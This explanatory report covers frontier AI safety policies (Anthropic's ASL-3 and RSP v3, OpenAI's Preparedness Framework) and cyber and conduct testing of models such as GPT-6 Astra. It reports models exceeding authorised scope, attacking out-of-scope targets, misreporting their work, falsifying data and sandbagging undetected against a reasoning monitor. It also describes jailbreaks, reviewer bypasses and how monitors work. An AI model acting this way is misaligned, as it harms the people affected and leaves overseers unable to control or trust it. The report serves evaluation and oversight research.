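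Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which removes one source of inflated scores. Scale's research lead presented DualChem as a way to study how much a novice gains from a model, but a question set cannot measure that without novices. The laboratory trial gives good reason to expect the gain to be smaller than the scores suggest.

### Guarding the weights

Half of ASL-3 covers use of the model through Anthropic's own service. The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's defences across many questions, because building a weapon would take long and repeated help. Anthropic also runs slower checks for attacks that the classifiers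 missed and offers rewards to outsiders who report new ones. Vetted customers can get exemptions for legitimate research.

None of this applies to a stolen copy of the model, so the other half of ASL-3 consists of more than 100 security controls that guard against theft.

The first is two-party control. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee must identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs someone else's approval. This adds little security, though, if the second person approves requests without reading the reason.

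Another control is allowlisting, which lets employees' computers run only programs on an approved list. This stops malware from starting even if ordinary antivirus programs would not recognise it as harmful. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting blocks less sophisticated malware when combined with software that monitors the computers for signs of attack.

The control most specific to AI limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that files as large as the weights take a long time to steal. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, copying a model of, say, 2 terabytes would take about 23 days. At 1 gigabyte a second, it would take about 33 minutes.

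A limit like this gives the defenders three weeks to notice a thief who has already broken in, but it does not itself stop the thief. It helps only if they are watching the traffic, and less if the thief can compress the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped to lower them until an undetected theft became very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network.

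The method also protects only large amounts of data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that developers use to build their models. An employee could give away some of this knowledge in a short conversation, which no limit on data traffic would slow down.

### Which attackers ASL-3 does not claim to stop

RAND, an American research institute, had earlier published the standard reference on stolen weights, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels by the attackers a system can withstand. *Security*, a talk on protecting weights in data centres, describes level 1 as a defence against amateurs and level 3 as one against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 2 covers professional but opportunistic attackers. Level 4 would protect against theft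 by states, and level 5 is for a developer that a leading state has made a priority target.

Anthropic did not define ASL-3 in RAND's terms, but the two can be compared by the attackers they cover. ASL-3 covers activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the broad, untargeted campaigns that some states run. Anthropic does not claim that it stops attacks by states that target the company specifically, or attacks by about ten other groups in the world with comparable resources. For outside attackers, this is roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3.

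Anthropic promises less protection against theft by insiders. It covers only "basic" insiders, meaning employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights. Insiders who have standing access, or who can request temporary access, are out of scope. Two-party control makes theft harder for them too, but Anthropic does not promise that it would stop them.

Until May 2025, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders on 14 May, the same month it declared the standard met. The change mattered more than Anthropic's description of it as minor suggests, because these insiders could copy the weights most easily.

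Anthropic left states out because it judged that they would gain little from the model, since they can already call on experts and laboratories. This reasoning fits the ASL-3 threshold, which is about novices. But a state that stole the model could publish or sell it, making it available to the novices ASL-3 is meant to keep from using it.

### The 2026 policy and the pledge to pause

Anthropic was supposed to strengthen security as its models improved. In earlier versions of the policy, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge.

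Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests were ambiguous, so it could seldom prove to other companies or governments that a threshold had been crossed. Governments had shifted from safety rules towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

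These reasons stem from a collective action problem. If one developer stops and the others do not, the risk remains and the most cautious company loses its influence. Williams and Freund add that when crossing a threshold would force a company to stop work, its staff have a motive to conclude that the model has not crossed it. This was a serious flaw in a policy that depended on the company's own reading of ambiguous tests.

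Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least the ASL-3 protections regardless. Security at RAND's level 4 is now an industry recommendation, and Anthropic intends to adopt measures of that kind only if others do or if it has a clear lead. In place of the pledge, the company promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not regard as binding, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than the public ones, and explain why Anthropic went ahead.

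Critics objected most to the loss of a firm commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the company was now relying on arguments it found reasonable, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, a description that fits the insider exemption of May 2025.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the essay at the forum LessWrong replied that this was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them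 and that he should hold the company to it.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to a more favourable view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break under pressure. Their argument is persuasive about the old pledge, which had an escape clause in a footnote, but less persuasive about its replacement. As they point out, a report disclosing an unacceptable risk and justifying the release will cause much less alarm than a pause would have. They also fear that other developers will copy the retreat from the pledge without publishing similar reports.

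They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. Version 3.0 required an independent review only for a "highly capable" model whose report the company had significantly redacted, and Anthropic's models at the time did not meet that condition. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, its fifth version in less than five months.

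## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: cyber tests that limited who got access

Testers can let a model attempt an entire computer attack because every step takes place on computers, whereas a novice has to carry out a model's biology advice by hand. They do this on a cyber range, a simulated company network with its own machines, accounts and security flaws. The model starts with little access and a target deep inside the network. It has to find out what it can reach, obtain a password or exploit a flaw, use that to enter another machine, and repeat this until it gets to the target. Testers record how many steps it completes.

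The UK AI Security Institute has a cyber range with a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version did so in six of ten in May.

Finishing a 32-step attack requires high reliability at every step. If the steps are independent and equally hard, and the model gets one try at each, it needs a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish the attack 30% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. A small improvement on single steps can therefore double the number of completed attacks.

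Ten attempts are too few to measure that improvement well. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in about a quarter of such comparisons. Even three successes, though, are enough to show that a model can complete the attack.

A range like this also has no active defenders to notice a strange login and close the account. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can retry freely has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. On a defended network, the first failure may raise an alarm and prevent a second attempt. The results are therefore a better guide to attacks on small, poorly defended networks than on well-guarded ones.

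Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. It later offered a single model under two names with different safeguards, Claude Fable for general use and Claude Mythos for restricted use. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in summer 2026. OpenAI had published a rule for such a model more than a year earlier, so outsiders can compare its actions with that rule.

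### The Preparedness Framework

The rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, revised on 15 April 2025. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves AI itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

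In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the number of attacks. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity, without human help, in many hardened systems that people critically depend on. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned about a larger volume of familiar attacks at High and about harm "with no ready precedent" at Critical.

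A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, partly because OpenAI's own infrastructure is among the systems it might break into. For Critical models, the policy requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any. The policy's appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached Critical.

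The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and can act without its advice. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may bring in outside testers and experts when it thinks a case warrants them, but they have no vote.

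### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had treated some of its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. On 6 August, after several days of tests and advice from experts, it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which said "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4 and biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, says the company had already treated a threshold as crossed in such cases "out of an abundance of caution".

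In the announcement, OpenAI introduced new controls on Astra's development. It required isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, stronger protection of the model weights, and monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

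Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained the controls in more detail. Code written by a model had to run in stronger sandboxes, and a break-in at one point was not supposed to give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Automated monitors examined the model's actions and its written reasoning. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power of the work it covered. A significant number of Astra's workloads were still on hold.

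On 1 September, OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, the first for any of its models, and released the model two days later. By then it had also restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, one of several runs it had held back that summer.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. This is the most striking score in the system card but one of the least informative, because the model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, and Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given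 and instead used a different one it recalled from an earlier case.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. Another test, ExploitGym, counts only complete exploits that use the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4% on this stricter measure, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

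Expert-led trials on real software came closest to the wording of the Critical threshold, which is about what a model can do without human intervention. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents working under its direction. The specialists watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research, as an expert would in ordinary work to keep the model away from dead ends.

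Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain control of the system, starting from local access.

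Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. In a set of shorter exercises, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% of the time at evasion, the skill hardest to test on a cyber range without defenders.

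OpenAI and Irregular used different targets and set-ups, so their findings can both be right. But the threshold requires success against *many* hardened systems, and OpenAI has described successes against one browser and one operating system in its own trials. OpenAI could have relied on Irregular's result to keep Astra at High. It chose the more cautious Critical rating, even though this made release harder to justify.

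### Did the release keep the rule?

The answer depends partly on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only from the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI had little left to halt, since it had nearly finished Astra and released it two days later. That reading would make the rule almost useless, because its purpose is to protect people while a model is in development.

Other parts of the policy suggest an earlier date, because they call for extra safeguards on models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. On that basis, the rule was relevant from 7 August at the latest, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical. A strict reading would then have required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard, but it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls.

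Some of Astra's development took place while OpenAI was still working out what safe development required. On 18 August, the company described its security requirements as ones it had defined over the preceding weeks and "started implementing". OpenAI could reply that the new controls were the standard, and that work which met them had no reason to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) gives that reply some support, since it presented the slowdown as an application of the policy.

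The standard itself is also hard to find. OpenAI announced the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), which required safeguards to stop malicious users from getting Astra's help with serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that Astra might take without being asked. The announcement describes many measures for both purposes but sets no pass mark, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards must stop.

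The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised the policy for this kind of vagueness. The High standard requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase the blogger thought would suit any level of danger. OpenAI used the same phrase to justify releasing a Critical model. Without a more precise test, readers can't tell how much more the company had to do for a Critical model than for a High one.

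Such a test would naturally have belonged in a revised policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but on 1 September OpenAI applied its 2025 thresholds and mentioned no new version. It therefore released its first Critical model before publishing the general rules for such models. This did not quite break a promise, because OpenAI had said in 2025 only that it "expected" to update the policy first. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the larger test was whether the next version would turn the emergency measures into permanent requirements.

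OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. Both the leaders and the group drew on an internal report. OpenAI published only a summary of it because the full version could help attackers. Irregular measured what Astra could do, and four private companies tried to get past its safeguards. OpenAI used their work as evidence, but these outside testers had no power over its decision.

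The evidence on misuse was fairly good. When tested with attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's product also has separate classifiers to block dangerous replies when the model does not refuse. OpenAI's automated red-teaming found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. None of the four outside companies found a jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. Their failure is more reassuring because they had more information than an ordinary attacker, including which part of the safeguards had blocked them.

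Protection against Astra's own unauthorised actions was less certain. OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within security limits more reliably than its predecessor, and the company monitors the model's reasoning and actions in use. But the monitoring runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

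In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor noticed fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do this unprompted. The result casts little doubt on the cyber rating, which was already the highest available. It is more troubling for biology, where OpenAI relied on Astra's low scores when it concluded that the model was below Critical.

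OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its conduct. It disclosed its doubts within a day, delayed its own work and spent heavily on monitoring, and these steps probably made the model's development and release safer. Under its policy, the Safety Advisory Group is also asked to recommend measures that disrupt work as little as possible, and halting all work would have delayed safety research on Astra too. But the company wrote the standard as it went along, applied it and judged the result, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The 2025 rule was that the standard would come before development, and OpenAI did not clearly keep to that order.

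### Who gets which abilities

Refusing every request for an exploit would be safer for the public but would hurt the people who protect computer systems. A defender who suspects a flaw often needs a working exploit to show that the flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. An attacker wants the same exploit and can ask for it in the same words, so a filter that looks only at the text can't reliably tell the two requests apart.

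Tiered access is meant to solve this by checking the user. Everyone gets the same underlying model, but vetted users receive help that the public version refuses. OpenAI calls its cyber programme Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply by proving their identity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the most advanced features would first go to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access through a tier called Daybreak Blue, whose individual members must turn on extra account security.

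In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed far more cyber tasks in the Daybreak Blue tier than with the public safeguards. Its completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw can be used, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on authorised mock attacks. With Daybreak Blue, it also completed 100% of tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. Daybreak Blue does not remove every limit, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test covering a wider range of cyber work.

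GPT-5.6 Sol scored similarly with Daybreak Blue, including 90% on proof-of-concept exploits. These tests therefore mainly measure what each tier permits, and show little about how much better Astra is at the work. They do show that defenders outside the programme lose a great deal, because the public version can still review code for security flaws but will seldom demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable.

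Vetting also has limits, because an identity check can establish who a customer is but not what she will later do with an exploit or whether someone has stolen her account. OpenAI's risk analysis includes stolen accounts, trusted users who exceed their permissions, and people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests across several sessions or accounts. Extra login security helps with stolen accounts, and OpenAI keeps monitoring vetted users, but monitoring still has to distinguish misuse from legitimate work that looks much the same.

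The separation between tiers also depends on the public version's safeguards. The public version still has the abilities it refuses to use, so anyone with a reliable jailbreak could get some of what vetted users get without applying. Tightening the safeguards to prevent this also blocks more legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that the system might interrupt long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

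Limiting access burdens some defenders more than others. A large security company can apply early and has staff to handle the paperwork, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may have to wait. Meanwhile, attackers may find flaws in her software using other models or on their own. Giving a few defenders early access can still protect her if they find and report those flaws first, but she then depends on the AI company's choice of whom to trust and on those defenders' willingness to examine her code.

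## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release withheld after tests of the model's conduct

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the tasks it was authorised to do, and it did not always report accurately what it had done.

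### What OpenAI and the press reported

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal why the company withheld the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for telling users about its work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes misreported what it had done. Misreporting makes unauthorized actions more dangerous, because a user who relies on the model's final report can't tell that it exceeded its instructions.

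As OpenAI wanted, GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", the company's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to make a model both persistent and respectful of limits. An agent that gives up at the first error message is little use for long jobs, but the error may come from either a broken connection or a deliberate access restriction. A model trained to keep going may learn to work around both.

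The press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell what standard the model had to meet or how far it fell short. They do report that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the comparison mattered. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. Withholding the model fits that promise, and it delayed a flagship product just before the company's developer conference.

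Digital Trends reported that OpenAI would look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The next Astra model released to the public was GPT-6.2, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented as its new frontier model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card as saying that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the faults that held back GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the new models, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't check.

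### How a conduct test is built

A conduct test needs a task, an opportunity to misbehave, and a rule for deciding whether the model took it. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra, for example, starts just after a command has been blocked in Codex, where a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. When this reviewer blocks a command as unsafe, it tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. The agent can then stop, look for a safer method, try a similar command again, or exploit a badly configured reviewer. Either of the last two counts as a failure.

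Starting a test at the awkward moment saves a lot of computing time, since an agent might otherwise work for hours without meeting a refusal. Testers also have to make sure the model can finish the task honestly. OpenAI's simulated office tasks have ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but they always include a safe way to finish. If the model could finish only by breaking a rule, the test would mainly measure whether it gives up.

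The model's choices are partly random, so testers run each scenario several times. They also vary the scenarios, because a quirk may appear only with one company name or one type of file. People would take too long to read thousands of long transcripts, so another language model usually grades them against written criteria, and people check a sample of its grades.

The files, websites and colleagues in the scenario are often simulated too. Whenever the agent runs a command or sends a message, another model writes a plausible response, so the agent can attempt something harmful without affecting anyone. But the simulator has to stay consistent for hundreds of steps, because a wrong file size or a reply that contradicts an earlier one may reveal that the scenario is a test.

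### The UK institute's scope test of GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a conduct test of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent was given a difficult security exercise and a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The agent could therefore try to solve the exercise by attacking an outside software project that was not on the list.

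A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times, with a limit of 200 turns. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, played the computers and people that the agent dealt with, so the agent could not reach any real system. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber filters to see the full range of the agent's behaviour. They think the filters would probably have blocked much of what it did.

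GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer scenarios, completed none.

The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be due to chance. If the 500 runs were independent, the 95% margin of error around Astra's 29.2% would be about 4 percentage points. But the five runs of each scenario have a lot in common. In the extreme case, where all five always end the same way, there are effectively only 100 observations, and the margin is 9 points. Astra's range would then be 20% to 38%, still well above Sol's range of about 2% to 11%.

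The difference may not be due entirely to willingness to attack. Some runs ended because the agent got stuck at an earlier step. A more capable model gets stuck less often, so it may complete more attacks even if it doesn't start more. The institute considers its rates lower bounds because some of the stuck runs might have gone further with more time.

The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke attacks, so the 29.2% rate is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. The rate also depends on the details of the test. The institute's preliminary result, included in the system card OpenAI published earlier in September, was 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. The researchers made the simulation more realistic after their early tests, which may account for some of the increase.

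In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to overstep, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra then attacked in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. Much of the problem therefore came from Astra reading incomplete instructions permissively, which customers can reduce by writing clearer ones. The four remaining cases are more worrying because the instructions left no ambiguity about scope.

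In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A supervisor would want an agent to ask, and a person might also have taken "proceed" as a yes. The institute reasonably counted these attacks as unsanctioned, because a stock reply to every question does not authorise any specific action. When an agent runs overnight with such a reply in place, no person is available to answer its requests.

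### Why OpenAI's own tests pointed the other way

OpenAI had concluded from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. The first five rows below come from the company's system card and the last from the UK institute. Every figure is a failure rate.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
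| Warnings | Seeking a way round an access error or policy notice | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking the test's own infrastructure to get the answer | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office tasks | Unauthorised purchases, data leaks and similar harm | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office tasks with rules on when to ask the user | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Scope test by Souly and colleagues | Completing an attack on an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

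The results of the honeypot test and the scope test seem the hardest to reconcile, since both gave the model a nearly impossible security exercise. But the tests offered different ways to overstep. OpenAI planted its honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable service, inside the test environment, while the UK institute's targets were outside projects on the simulated internet. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and what Astra learned from it may have carried over to only one of these situations.

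OpenAI warns that a score of zero on the honeypot does not prove that Astra would respect every boundary. A conduct test covers only the opportunities for misconduct that its designers thought of. The company knew of the UK institute's preliminary result when it released GPT-6 Astra, and relied on filters and monitoring to contain the remaining risk. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 four weeks later therefore did not reflect a policy of withholding every model that had overstepped in a test.

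### When the model recognises the test

Test awareness can distort all of these rates. Suppose a model oversteps in 5% of real tasks, and in 5% of the tests it mistakes for real tasks. If it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the testers observe

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0% = 1%.

If the testers knew how many tests the model had recognised, they could find the true failure rate by dividing the observed rate by 0.2, the share of tests it had not recognised. Usually, they know only how often the model wrote about being tested. If it did so in half of all runs and the testers discarded those runs, the failure rate among the rest would be 2%, still below the true rate, because the model would have recognised many of the remaining tests without writing about it.

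Clean results are also weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 800 of those runs as tests, only the other 200 are informative, and the bound rises to 1.5%.

Newer OpenAI models more often mention being tested. When the company had two models continue the same past coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness of being evaluated in 2.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 9.6%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 mentioned being evaluated in 27.7% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 41.1%. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. OpenAI reported still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

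One of Apollo's results shows how hard it is to allow for this. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. If Astra were no more honest than Sol but always behaved well when it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise more than 99% of the runs in which it would otherwise have falsified data. It mentioned being evaluated in at most about half of Apollo's samples, so either Astra is more honest in this task or it often recognises tests without saying so. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

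Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may attack targets it would otherwise spare if it concludes that they are simulated. If the model in the first example oversteps in 30% of the tests it recognises, the observed rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%, or 25%, five times the true rate. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of Astra's attacks. In some runs, Astra correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

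Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in a later study at the institute, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They left GPT-6 Astra out of part of the study because the model was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. But they advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model has said the situation isn't real, because it may also say this when the situation is real. During a real security incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated.

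That advice is sound for a developer deciding on a release. A model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if it can reliably tell simulations from real situations. The researchers also saw the opposite effect in Claude Opus 5.5. It carried out no attacks in this part of the study, and they think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

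### Tests built from real work

The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI had already replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast how new models would behave. For GPT-6 Astra it did the same with 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff. Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the test must also reproduce how files and tools respond to the new model's actions. A language model simulated those responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

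To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and replayed versions of each task and asked which was real. The judge chose the replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This comparison is better evidence than a test designed to tempt a model into misconduct, although it does not rule out that the models recognized they were being evaluated without mentioning it.

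Some of the improvement could also be misconduct that the grader missed, because it judged misconduct from the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than Sol's does. The tasks came from OpenAI's employees, whose work differs from that of its customers. People also give a stronger model harder jobs and wider permissions, which don't appear in records of what they asked an older model to do.

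### Longer conversations

Short tests can miss misconduct that develops gradually. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic criticised tests that rely on single prompts and refusal rates. Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user asks a series of questions about finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. The questions seem harmless individually but together reveal a plan for a romance scam.

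Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The conversation can then develop differently each time, which makes the test harder to memorise. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point, so longer conversations produce higher failure rates even if its behaviour stays the same. A 1% chance of failure at each turn becomes an 18% chance over 20 turns (1 − 0.99²⁰), so testers can fairly compare two models only over conversations of similar length.

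Longer tests do little to prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested, and may make recognition easier, since each extra turn gives the simulated user another chance to say something no real person would. Longer tests also depend heavily on automated graders. Anthropic says these graders can miss harmful content and give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer. A grader may pass a dangerous answer because the answer includes a warning.

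### Signals inside the model

Testers could also look for recognition that a model does not put into words. Before a model chooses each word, it turns text into large sets of internal numbers called activations. Researchers can record activations from examples with and without some feature, such as an attempt to bypass a safeguard, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses such classifiers to check every token a monitored model produces, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators.

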